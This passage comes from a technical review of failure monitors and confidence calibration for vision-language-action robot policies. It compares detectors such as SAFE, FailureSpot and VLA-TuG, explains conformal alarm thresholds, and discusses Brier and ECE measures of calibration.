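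Testing on held-out tasks exposes some of these shortcuts. It also helps to use equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, as Gu and colleagues did on the real arm, or to calculate the AUROC separately for each task.

Whole-run labels also mislabel individual moments. In the cup episode, the first 4 seconds were fine, but a failure label for the whole run would cover them too. Park and colleagues address this without asking anyone to label moments. Their training method, Hide-and-Seek, has two rules:

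- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The detector can give a high score to any moment of the failed run, so the normal moments can keep low scores.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should exceed the average before it by a set margin.

Hide-and-Seek raised balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 by about 19 percentage points compared with giving every moment the label of its run. Its lead over SAFE-MLP was smaller, perhaps because SAFE's training already puts more weight on later moments. On held-out tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for SAFE-MLP. On a real arm running π0.5, it reached 91% and 97% on two sets of held-out tasks, compared with 80% and 88%.

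Ma and colleagues do use labels for moments, but only a few. FailureSpot first trains a detector on the movement signals described above, which need no labels. It then picks the runs about which the detector is least certain, and a person marks when the robot went off course and, if it recovered, when. The team labelled 15% of the runs from three LIBERO-10 tasks, which is at most about 22 runs, and tested on the other seven tasks. These are the AUROCs for individual moments:

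| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot-MLP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FAIL-Detect's learned score | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| STAC with a single plan | 0.64 | 0.84 | – |

FailureSpot is far ahead on π0, slightly ahead on π0-FAST and about level with SAFE on OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare. The π0 result is surprising because the movement signals alone scored only 0.31 there. Yet training on them first worked better than training first on whole-run labels, which gave 0.80 after the same kind of fine-tuning. The movement signals may still have helped because a detector can easily reverse a signal that is consistently wrong.

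Labeling individual moments also makes it harder for a monitor to learn which tasks are difficult, because most failed runs then include moments from the same task that are labeled normal.

### Does a monitor need examples of failure?

Römer and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't be trained on failures, because collecting them is dangerous and no collection could cover everything that might go wrong. But Gu and colleagues argue that a monitor trained only on successes treats anything new as a failure, which is a poor assumption for a VLA meant to handle new tasks. A detector can learn from failed runs which departures from normal behavior matter.

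Bhardwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They also introduced a success-only monitor, Progress Probes, which measures progress instead of novelty. In a successful run of length T, the share of the run remaining at time t is 1 − t/T. The team fits a linear formula that estimates this share from π0.5's internal features. The failure score is

estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. The score is positive when the robot is behind schedule.

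They tested the monitors in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, on 600 runs of six tasks, and on a real arm with 20 runs for each of six other tasks. Half of all runs were failures. For held-out tasks, they trained on three tasks at a time and tested on the rest. The table gives AUROCs, for whole runs in simulation and for individual moments on the real arm:

| Monitor | Trained on failures? | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, held-out tasks | Real arm, held-out tasks |
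|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Progress Probes | No | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| FAIL-Detect's learned score | No | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| FIPER's novelty score | No | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| FIPER's entropy score | No | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

What a monitor measures seems to matter more than whether its training data include failures. Novelty scores do well on familiar tasks, but their performance drops sharply on held-out tasks in simulation, as Gu and colleagues would predict. Progress Probes shows that a monitor can still work without failure data if it measures something more relevant than novelty.

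Training on failures still helped monitors detect when a robot was failing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored individual moments in simulation, SAFE-MLP, which learns from failures, reached 0.87 on held-out tasks and Progress Probes reached 0.79. Progress Probes did better on real robots, but those results are much less certain because each task had only ten failures. Its score for pouring coffee beans was 0.84 when that task was held out and 0.26 when the training data included it, a difference that is hard to explain except as noise.

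Once a run lasts longer than the average successful run, the term in brackets becomes negative, so the Progress Probes score also rises over time even if the features don't change. This gives the method an advantage because failed runs tend to last until the time limit. A simple timer might achieve part of the same accuracy, which a direct comparison would test.

A team needs failures to test any monitor, so labelling when things go wrong in a couple of dozen of them adds little work. FailureSpot's results on π0 suggest that this labelling can be worthwhile.

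### Why an accurate alarm can still be useless

The AUROC for whole runs treats late and early alarms the same, so it can favour a monitor that is accurate but slow. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, STAC scored almost 1.00 for precision and recall, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But STAC detected failures later, at 0.31 of the run compared with 0.18 for VLA-FAIL. These detection times are averages over different levels of precision, with a missed failure counted as 1.

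Bhardwaj and colleagues set each monitor's false alarm rate to 5% and counted how many failures it had caught by each point in the run:

| Monitor | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Progress Probes | 19% | 54% | 64% |

SAFE-MLP catches the most failures in the end, but SAFE-LSTM would be the better choice for an operator who needs time to step in.

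Published detection times are hard to compare because definitions differ. Gu and colleagues count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude missed failures, so a monitor that caught only obvious failures could look fast. Neither measure shows whether the alarm came before or after the error. Recorded error times would show this, but Seligmann and colleagues consider them arbitrary when a policy may retry.

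A monitor can predict failure more accurately after it has seen more of a run. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, which lasted up to 220 actions, their monitor's AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60.

A team can also undercount false alarms if it looks only at the current score. After 60 actions, that monitor's score was above the threshold in 12.5% of the runs that went on to succeed, but it had been above the threshold at some point in 50.7% of them. If the first alarm stops the robot, the false alarm rate by then is 50.7%.

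### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 4% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 runs:

- 40 runs fail, and the monitor catches 36 of them.
- 960 runs succeed, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 96 of them.

Only 36 of the 132 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. If half the runs failed, as in the test set Bhardwaj and colleagues used, 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Results from such test sets are therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be correct on a reliable robot.

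Lowering the false alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are real more than catching the last few failures does. If the monitor caught every failure but had a 10% false alarm rate, 29% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 90% of failures with a 1% false alarm rate, 79% would be real. The absence of an alarm is informative even with the original monitor, since only 4 of the 868 runs without one fail (about 0.5%).

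Whether catching 36 failures justifies 96 unnecessary stops depends on how disruptive each stop is and how much harm each failure would do. If a stop takes an operator ten seconds, the false alarms take 16 minutes of operator time per 1,000 runs. That is worthwhile if a failure breaks a machine, but probably not if the robot has only missed a cup and could try again.

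## How is an alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

A monitor's false alarm rate depends on its threshold. SAFE, FailureSpot and several other recent monitors set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates a threshold from the scores of past runs and limits how often that threshold errs. The method works with any failure score, but only if new runs resemble the past ones.

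### From successful runs to a threshold

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. It has four steps.

1. The engineer chooses a limit α on the false alarm rate, such as 10%.
2. The monitor scores each run, and the engineer notes the run's highest score. Only this number matters, because a run triggers an alarm if its highest score exceeds the threshold.
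3. The engineer sorts the n highest scores from low to high.
4. The threshold is the score with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score.

If the robot completes a new run under the same conditions as the other 19, the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new run's highest score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 20. It triggers an alarm only if it exceeds the 18th-lowest of the old scores, so it must rank 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%, and ties can only lower it.

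If n is too small, k exceeds n and no score has that rank. A 10% limit therefore requires at least 9 successful runs, and a 5% limit at least 19.

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Any one set may contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. With 19 runs, about 42% of calibration sets give an actual false alarm rate above 10%, and about 8% give a rate above 20%. With 199 runs, the rate is usually between 6% and 14%.

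The 10% is also an average over runs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one particular run, however much calibration data is used. If half the jobs are stacking and half are pouring, the monitor could raise false alarms in 2% of successful stacking runs and 18% of successful pouring runs. Calibrating each task separately would fix this imbalance, but each task would then need its own nine successful runs.

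### A threshold that changes during the run

A constant threshold can delay alarms when scores rise even in normal runs, as they do in SAFE-MLP, which keeps a running total. Suppose a monitor updates its total 60 times per run and adds about 0.1 each time in normal runs. Successful runs end near 6, so a constant threshold has to be around 7 to avoid false alarms. If the robot starts to fail after 10 updates and the monitor then adds 0.9 each time, the total takes seven more updates to pass 7. A threshold that rises during the run, staying 1 above the usual total, would catch the failure after two. Longer tasks need a higher constant threshold, which delays the alarm further.

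SAFE and FailureSpot therefore use a time-varying band. Let μₜ be the average score of successful runs at time t, and wₜ a measure of how much those scores normally vary at that time. For each held-out run, software finds the largest value of

(sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ,

where sₜ is the run's score at time t. It ranks these values as before, and the one with rank k becomes q. The monitor raises an alarm when sₜ exceeds μₜ + q·wₜ. Each run still contributes one number, so the ranking argument still works, provided that μ and w come from other runs. The limit also covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks the score.

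In the simulated tests of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, STAC with a constant threshold usually detected failures only after an average successful run would have ended. Some of that delay may come from STAC's score rather than its threshold. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a constant threshold with a band, using a score that doesn't accumulate over time. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the constant threshold caught 72.9% of failures on familiar tasks in time, and the band caught 54.4% with a similar false alarm rate. The band seems most useful for scores that rise over time even in successful runs.

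In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) prefer a constant threshold for another reason. A band assumes that every run reaches the same stage of the task at the same time. A robot may work more slowly in unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor would then judge a grasp by the threshold for carrying.

### What failed runs add

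Calibrating the threshold on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would also meet a 10% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

Engineers can limit misses in the same way if they have failed runs. With 19 failed runs, they take the highest score from each and set the threshold just below the lowest of these. The monitor misses a new failed run only if that run's highest score is the lowest of the 20, which has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of happening.

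With fewer failed runs, a 5% limit on misses forces the monitor to raise false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, proved that a warning system that relies on the ranks of T unsafe examples and misses at most a share ε of unsafe cases must have a false alarm rate of at least

1 − (1 + T)ε.

With a 5% limit on misses, the lowest theoretically possible false alarm rate is 95% without any failed runs, 50% with nine and zero with 19. Failure data therefore makes a useful limit on misses possible. The actual rate can be higher, because one failed run with a low score can lower the threshold and cause many false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 unsafe examples were enough to keep false alarms low in their tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping.

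*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a simulated quadcopter, fitted to 25 unsafe flights. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms, and the limit on misses still held.

For a policy that fails in 4% of runs, collecting 19 natural failures takes 475 rollouts on average. Staging failures would be quicker, but the limit would then apply only to staged failures. If a late alarm counts as a miss, each failed run also needs a record of when the error occurred, because only the scores before that time are used.

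The 5% is again an average. To be 90% confident that the threshold in use misses at most 5% of failures, an engineer needs 45 failed runs. Misses can also cluster, as Luo and colleagues point out, which matters more to a company with a large fleet than to the owner of one robot.

### VLA-TuG

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor, VLA-TuG, sets limits on false alarms and missed failures together. It is a small network that takes as input a VLA's internal features for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. At each prediction, it outputs a failure score and the likely type of failure, out of ten, in 0.12 ms on a graphics processor.

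Unlike SAFE, which trains on whole failed runs, VLA-TuG trains only on the part up to the moment of failure, so that the network learns what comes before a failure, not what follows it. On LIBERO-X, an extension of LIBERO with more varied tasks, three other ways of labelling reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average, though the difference was smaller on LIBERO-10. VLA-TuG's labels still cover the first, normal seconds of a failed run, so the network may partly learn which tasks are hard.

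The team released 3,180 labelled episodes from simulation, of which 1,537 failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model from Google, labelled the type and time of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed episode. Errors in these times could affect the results, because an alarm counts as early only if it comes at or before the labelled failure time. But when the team moved all the failure times one or two seconds later, the ranking of the monitors on LIBERO-X stayed the same.

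On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG had the best early detection in four of six settings, measured by the average share of failures caught in time as the false alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%. On LIBERO-X tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill, it scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for SAFE-LSTM. On a real arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and SAFE-LSTM 25.1%, not far above the 20% expected from flagging runs at random from the start.

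Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. The engineer chooses a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. Software then tries many constant thresholds and accepts one only if its results on the calibration runs would be very unlikely for a threshold that broke either target. For example, with 80 successful calibration runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, an accepted threshold can flag at most 6 of those runs. At most one calibration set in ten should lead to a threshold that breaks a target. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

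The team repeated the procedure 14 times on LIBERO-X, holding out different tasks or skills. On new runs of familiar tasks, both targets were met every time the method returned a threshold. The next table shows how often they were met on unseen tasks. The last two columns show the results of applying ordinary conformal prediction to the same monitor in all 14 experiments.

| False alarm limit | Target for failures caught in time | Experiments with a threshold | False alarm limit held | Early detection target held | Limit held, constant conformal threshold | Limit held, conformal band |
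|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, the bounds held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The method returned a threshold in only seven of the 14 experiments, and the 86% means that the bound on false alarms held in six of those seven. The 21% is the best result for the constant conformal threshold at limits of 15% or more, and the band reached 29%. These percentages are rough because several experiments shared the same unseen tasks.

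The targets in the 15% row guarantee very little, because a monitor that flagged a random 15% of runs at the start would meet both. The targets in the 20% row are more useful, but how useful depends on how often the robot fails. About 58% of the LIBERO-X episodes failed, and at that rate meeting both targets means that at least 71% of alarms are real. If only 4% of runs failed, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 7%.

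Much of VLA-TuG's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from using a more cautious threshold. Conformal prediction aims to keep the false alarm rate within the limit on average, so it can be expected to exceed the limit in many individual experiments, while Learn-then-Test leaves a wide margin. A constant conformal threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 15.6% on unseen tasks and caught 35.3% of failures in time. Learn-then-Test set for 20% produced 15.5% and caught 37.0%, though only in the seven experiments where it returned a threshold. An engineer could therefore get a similar result by setting conformal prediction to half the acceptable false alarm rate. Learn-then-Test adds a target for early detection and a warning, before the robot starts work, if the monitor can't meet both targets.

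### New tasks and retrained policies

None of these guarantees covers a new task. If successful runs of the new task tend to score higher than the calibration runs, a new one is no longer equally likely to take each rank, and will come 19th or 20th out of 20 more than 10% of the time. In *SAFE*, the false alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

The same thing can happen when only the scene changes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, bands set under familiar conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved by 10 cm. But when real robots handled a crumpled or unfamiliar towel, most monitors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The robots had often succeeded slowly or jerkily, so the higher scores were partly justified.

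A monitor can also rank runs well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Lee and Har set thresholds on ordinary LIBERO runs and tested them on LIBERO-PRO. When objects had moved in the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, FIPER's entropy score had an AUROC of 0.84, but its balanced accuracy at the calibrated threshold was only 63%.

Retraining the policy has a similar effect, even if the tasks stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, because the next one produces different runs. Retraining can also change the internal features that some monitors read, even where the robot's movements stay the same. A software update should therefore trigger a new calibration.

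### Remedies

Recalibrating in the new conditions is the most reliable remedy. Limiting false alarms to 10% requires only nine new successes, though a larger set gives a steadier threshold. Restoring a limit on misses also requires new failures, which are much harder to collect.

Another option is to prepare for likely changes in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with extra objects, changed scenes and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data of SAFE, without changing the policy. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine settings of α:

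| Test | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests, but with π0 on the real arm both had a lower F1 than a detector that raises an alarm in every run. Such a detector gets a high F1 when most runs fail, so this comparison is somewhat harsh. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that perturbed runs are exchangeable with the original ones, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover changes they left out.

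Engineers can also leave a margin for a limited change in conditions. If new conditions alter the probability of any event by at most ε, the false alarm rate is at most α + ε. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops this idea and uses ε = 0.142 in an example. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 20% with that ε, an engineer would calibrate for 5.8%, which takes at least 17 successful runs. However, ε is hard to know because estimating it requires data from the new conditions. The 2026 work on policy updates instead adds an offset to the threshold, based on how much the scores can change from one policy to the next. That change would be hard to bound for a large VLA.

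Finally, the threshold can adapt while the robot works. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, software could raise the threshold by 0.09 after each false alarm and lower it by 0.01 after each successful run without one. The threshold then stays level only if 10% of successful runs trigger an alarm. Such methods guarantee the target rate only in the long run, not at each step, as *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes. A robot could therefore have many false alarms in its first week in a new kitchen.

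Adapting the threshold also requires knowing which alarms were false. When an alarm stops the robot or a person takes over, no one can see whether the robot would have failed. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends adaptive thresholds to cases where a person gives feedback only some of the time. A team could collect such feedback for a monitor by letting the robot continue after a random share of alarms, when it is safe to do so.

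## Does a robot's confidence match its chance of success?

An alarm threshold only sorts runs into two groups. Someone deciding whether to let a robot carry a wine glass would rather have a calibrated probability of success, one that matches how often such runs succeed. Most policies don't output this probability, so researchers derive it from other signs of uncertainty.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

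Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, nobody can predict which way the next demonstrator will go, and more demonstrations wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A policy trained only on opaque cups may not grip a glass one properly, but a few demonstrations with glass cups would help.

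Lee and Har give the standard formula for separating the two. Let a be the action, x the observation, D the training data and θ the policy's parameters, which the data never pin down completely. Then

Var(a | x, D) = E[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var[E(a | x, θ)],

where the outer E and Var run over all versions of the policy that fit the data. The term before the plus sign is aleatoric: it is the average spread of actions within one version. The term after it is epistemic, and measures how far the versions' average actions differ.

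Suppose there are two versions. At the obstacle, each moves the gripper 5 cm left or 5 cm right with equal probability. The variance within each version is 25 cm² and both versions' average movement is zero, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. At the glass, one version always moves 5 cm left and the other always moves 5 cm right. The total variance is again 25 cm², but it is all epistemic.

Neither quantity is a probability of failure. The robot gets past the obstacle on either side, and it may well manage the unfamiliar glass.

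### Where the estimates come from

OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven action numbers into 256 bins and assigns every bin a probability. The simplest confidence score is the average probability of the seven chosen bins. This score takes almost no extra computation, but it describes the next movement rather than the outcome of the task.

Policies such as π0.5 generate continuous movements and have no bin probabilities. Engineers can instead sample several action chunks from the same observation and measure their spread, as FIPER's entropy score does. The policy's parameters stay fixed across samples, so the spread mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

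An ensemble comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty. Engineers measure how much several separately trained policies disagree, but they have to train and run every policy. Lee and Har create an ensemble with less computation by adding small random changes to one policy's weights. On LIBERO-PRO, disagreement among five versions of π0.5 had an average AUROC of 0.87 for detecting failed runs, compared with 0.81 for the spread of five sampled chunks. In 50 real runs with an unfamiliar black cup, a simple novelty score reached 0.95, compared with 0.86 for ensemble disagreement and 0.80 for chunk spread.

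*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy's internal features for an observation are from those for the training demonstrations. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, the method worked about as well as a two-policy ensemble and took as little as a fiftieth of the time. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's state can show which input is unfamiliar.

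A robot's confidence can also vary with the wording of an instruction. "Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" describe the same job, so any difference in confidence between them is noise. Averaging the confidence over many wordings reduces that noise.

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with results in groups of runs that have similar confidence. If group m contains nₘ of the N runs,

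ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |success rate of group m − average confidence of group m|.

The Brier score compares each run's confidence cᵢ with its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. Take ten invented rollouts:

| Confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
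| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. Changing the two confidence levels to 80% and 40% would lower the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20.

A constant guess of 60% would also have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten runs succeed. But it can't distinguish the runs that will fail from those that will succeed, and its Brier score of 0.24 is the worst of the three. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with π0.5 on LIBERO. A constant guess had a lower ECE than the paper's own method (0.017 against 0.062), but a worse Brier score (0.094 against 0.068) and a worse AUROC (0.50 against 0.88). A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence estimate is useful, especially for a policy that nearly always succeeds.

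### Why failed runs are indispensable

If we delete the four failures from the table, every group has a success rate of 100%. Both confidence levels then look too low, and any method that fits confidence to outcomes will raise them to 100%. Counting each failure twice would lower the overall success rate from 60% to 43%, and the fitted confidence would also fall.

VLAConf shows how far successes alone can go. A small network learns from successful demonstrations how familiar each step of a run is, which gives an unfamiliarity score u. Turning u into a probability takes a second stage, which fits two numbers, α and β, in

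probability of success = σ(β − αu),

where σ is the same function as in SAFE. This stage, called Platt scaling, uses labelled successes and failures. With only two numbers to fit, it doesn't need many of them.

### How well VLAs are calibrated

Zollo and Zemel describe *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (July 2025) as the first study of this question. They tested four VLAs that output tokens (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four LIBERO suites, with 500 runs per suite. Compressed versions of OpenVLA brought the total to 22 combinations. They measured confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement.

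The table shows some of their results. The last column is p(1 − p), the Brier score from always predicting the suite's success rate p.

| Policy and suite | Success | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, LIBERO-Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
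| NORA, LIBERO-Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA, LIBERO-Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

Policies that succeeded more often had better Brier scores, partly because p(1 − p) shrinks as the success rate p approaches 1. ECE also tended to fall as success rates rose for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but the trend wasn't clear for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because the latter two models' tokens don't stand for individual directions of movement.

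In all 22 combinations, the policy's confidence had a worse Brier score than the constant guess. The comparison slightly favors the constant guess, which is set using the success rate in advance, and recalibration could remove part of the policy's error. Still, Zollo and Zemel's conclusion that VLAs can already provide informative confidence signals seems too optimistic for confidence measured before the robot moves.

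For OpenVLA on three suites, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the run, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was also usually widest around the middle. Near the end, a robot that has already failed the task, for example by knocking over a bottle, may still assign a high probability to its next movement. To use confidence from the middle of a run, a live monitor would have to estimate the robot's progress, because the halfway point isn't known until the run ends.

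Zollo and Zemel tested two fixes:

- **Rephrasing.** A language model wrote 20 versions of each instruction, and the team averaged the confidence over them while the robot followed the original. For OpenVLA, ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on LIBERO-Spatial and from 0.151 to 0.116 on LIBERO-Goal. The Brier scores hardly moved (0.150 to 0.145, and 0.207 to 0.197), so rephrasing mainly corrected the general level of confidence. It is also slow. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a rephrasing method took 713 ms per estimate and VLAConf took 65 ms.
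- **Separate scaling.** The team applied Platt scaling to each of the seven action numbers separately, because gripper commands appear in nearly every demonstration while some wrist turns are rare. This gave a lower ECE than scaling the average, by almost 20% in some cases. It needs labelled outcomes, for which the team used a fifth of the runs.

Another option is to retrain the policy so that its own confidence reflects outcomes. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) paired moments from successful and failed OpenVLA runs of the same task and trained the policy to be more confident in the successful one. On 100 held-out starting states from LIBERO-10, AUROC rose from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.74. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%. That drop could be luck, but the training alters the probabilities from which the policy picks its actions, so it may plausibly have reduced success. A small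 linear formula applied to the unchanged policy's features reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining is better. For now the formula seems the safer choice because it leaves the policy's actions unchanged.

### Training each estimate on the next

A single confidence value given before a run can't reflect what happens during it. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) ask what the ideal confidence would be at every step.

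Let h be everything observed so far, Y the final outcome (1 or 0), and p the probability that Y = 1 given h, if the policy carries on. For a stated confidence c, the expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = p. The best confidence at each step is therefore the probability of eventual success from that step. In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function gives the expected future reward from each situation. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing otherwise, that expected reward is also p.

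This link matters because there is a well-known way to learn value functions. The chance of success now must equal the average chance of success one step later:

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | hₜ].

Temporal-difference learning uses this equation as a training rule. A network f estimates the chance of success at each step, and training reduces

(f(h₁) − f(h₂))² + (f(h₂) − f(h₃))² + … + (f(h_T) − y)².

Training compares only the last estimate with the real outcome y and moves each earlier estimate towards the next one. A slightly older copy of the network computes that next estimate, which keeps the target stable.

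Suppose 100 training runs reach a firm grasp on the cup, and 80 of them succeed. Two of the 100 started from an odd arm position, and both failed after the grasp. Training on final outcomes would push the estimated chance of success from that position towards 0%. Temporal-difference training would push it towards 80%, because both runs reached the same firm grasp as the others. The 80% estimate is better if the grasps are alike, but too optimistic if the odd start left the cup crooked in the gripper.

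Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained recurrent networks both ways, using either SAFE's internal features or only the policy's action probabilities. These are the Brier scores on held-out tasks:

| Policy and test | Features: final outcome | Features: next estimate | Probabilities: final outcome | Probabilities: next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
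| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |

The temporal-difference version was better in 10 of 11 comparisons. Action probabilities did about as well as internal features, which helps anyone who can't see inside the model. On the Franka arm, however, half the runs failed by design, so a constant guess of 50% would score 0.25. The best result there is only modestly better than that.

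AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank successes above failures, did not always improve when the probability estimates did. It rose in all five tests with action probabilities, but fell in three of six with internal features and in all six with SAFE's simpler network. An engineer who only needs an alarm may therefore gain nothing from the method. The estimates were also poor on a different robot. A network trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO runs had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, much worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time.

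The same estimates can help choose actions. On three held-out LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 55% of runs when software previewed ten possible actions in the simulator and picked the one with the highest estimate. With estimates trained on final outcomes instead, it succeeded in 50%. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings to preview actions this way.

### When averaging hides the critical moment

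Many confidence scores average uncertainty over the whole run. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) argues that this hides the few seconds that decide the outcome. Suppose a 500-step run has an entropy of 1 except during the 50 steps around a bad grasp, when it is 4. The average is 1.3, so a successful run with a steady entropy of 1.4 would look riskier.

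Taking the single highest value doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues found that it did worse than the average, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. Their method averages over a short window, slides the window along the run and keeps the highest result. It also gives more weight to steps where the arm reverses direction, and learns from labelled runs how much each of the seven action numbers should count. These are the AUROCs for OpenVLA:

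| Score | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Highest window | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| With weight on reversals | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| With learned weights | 0.94 | 0.84 |

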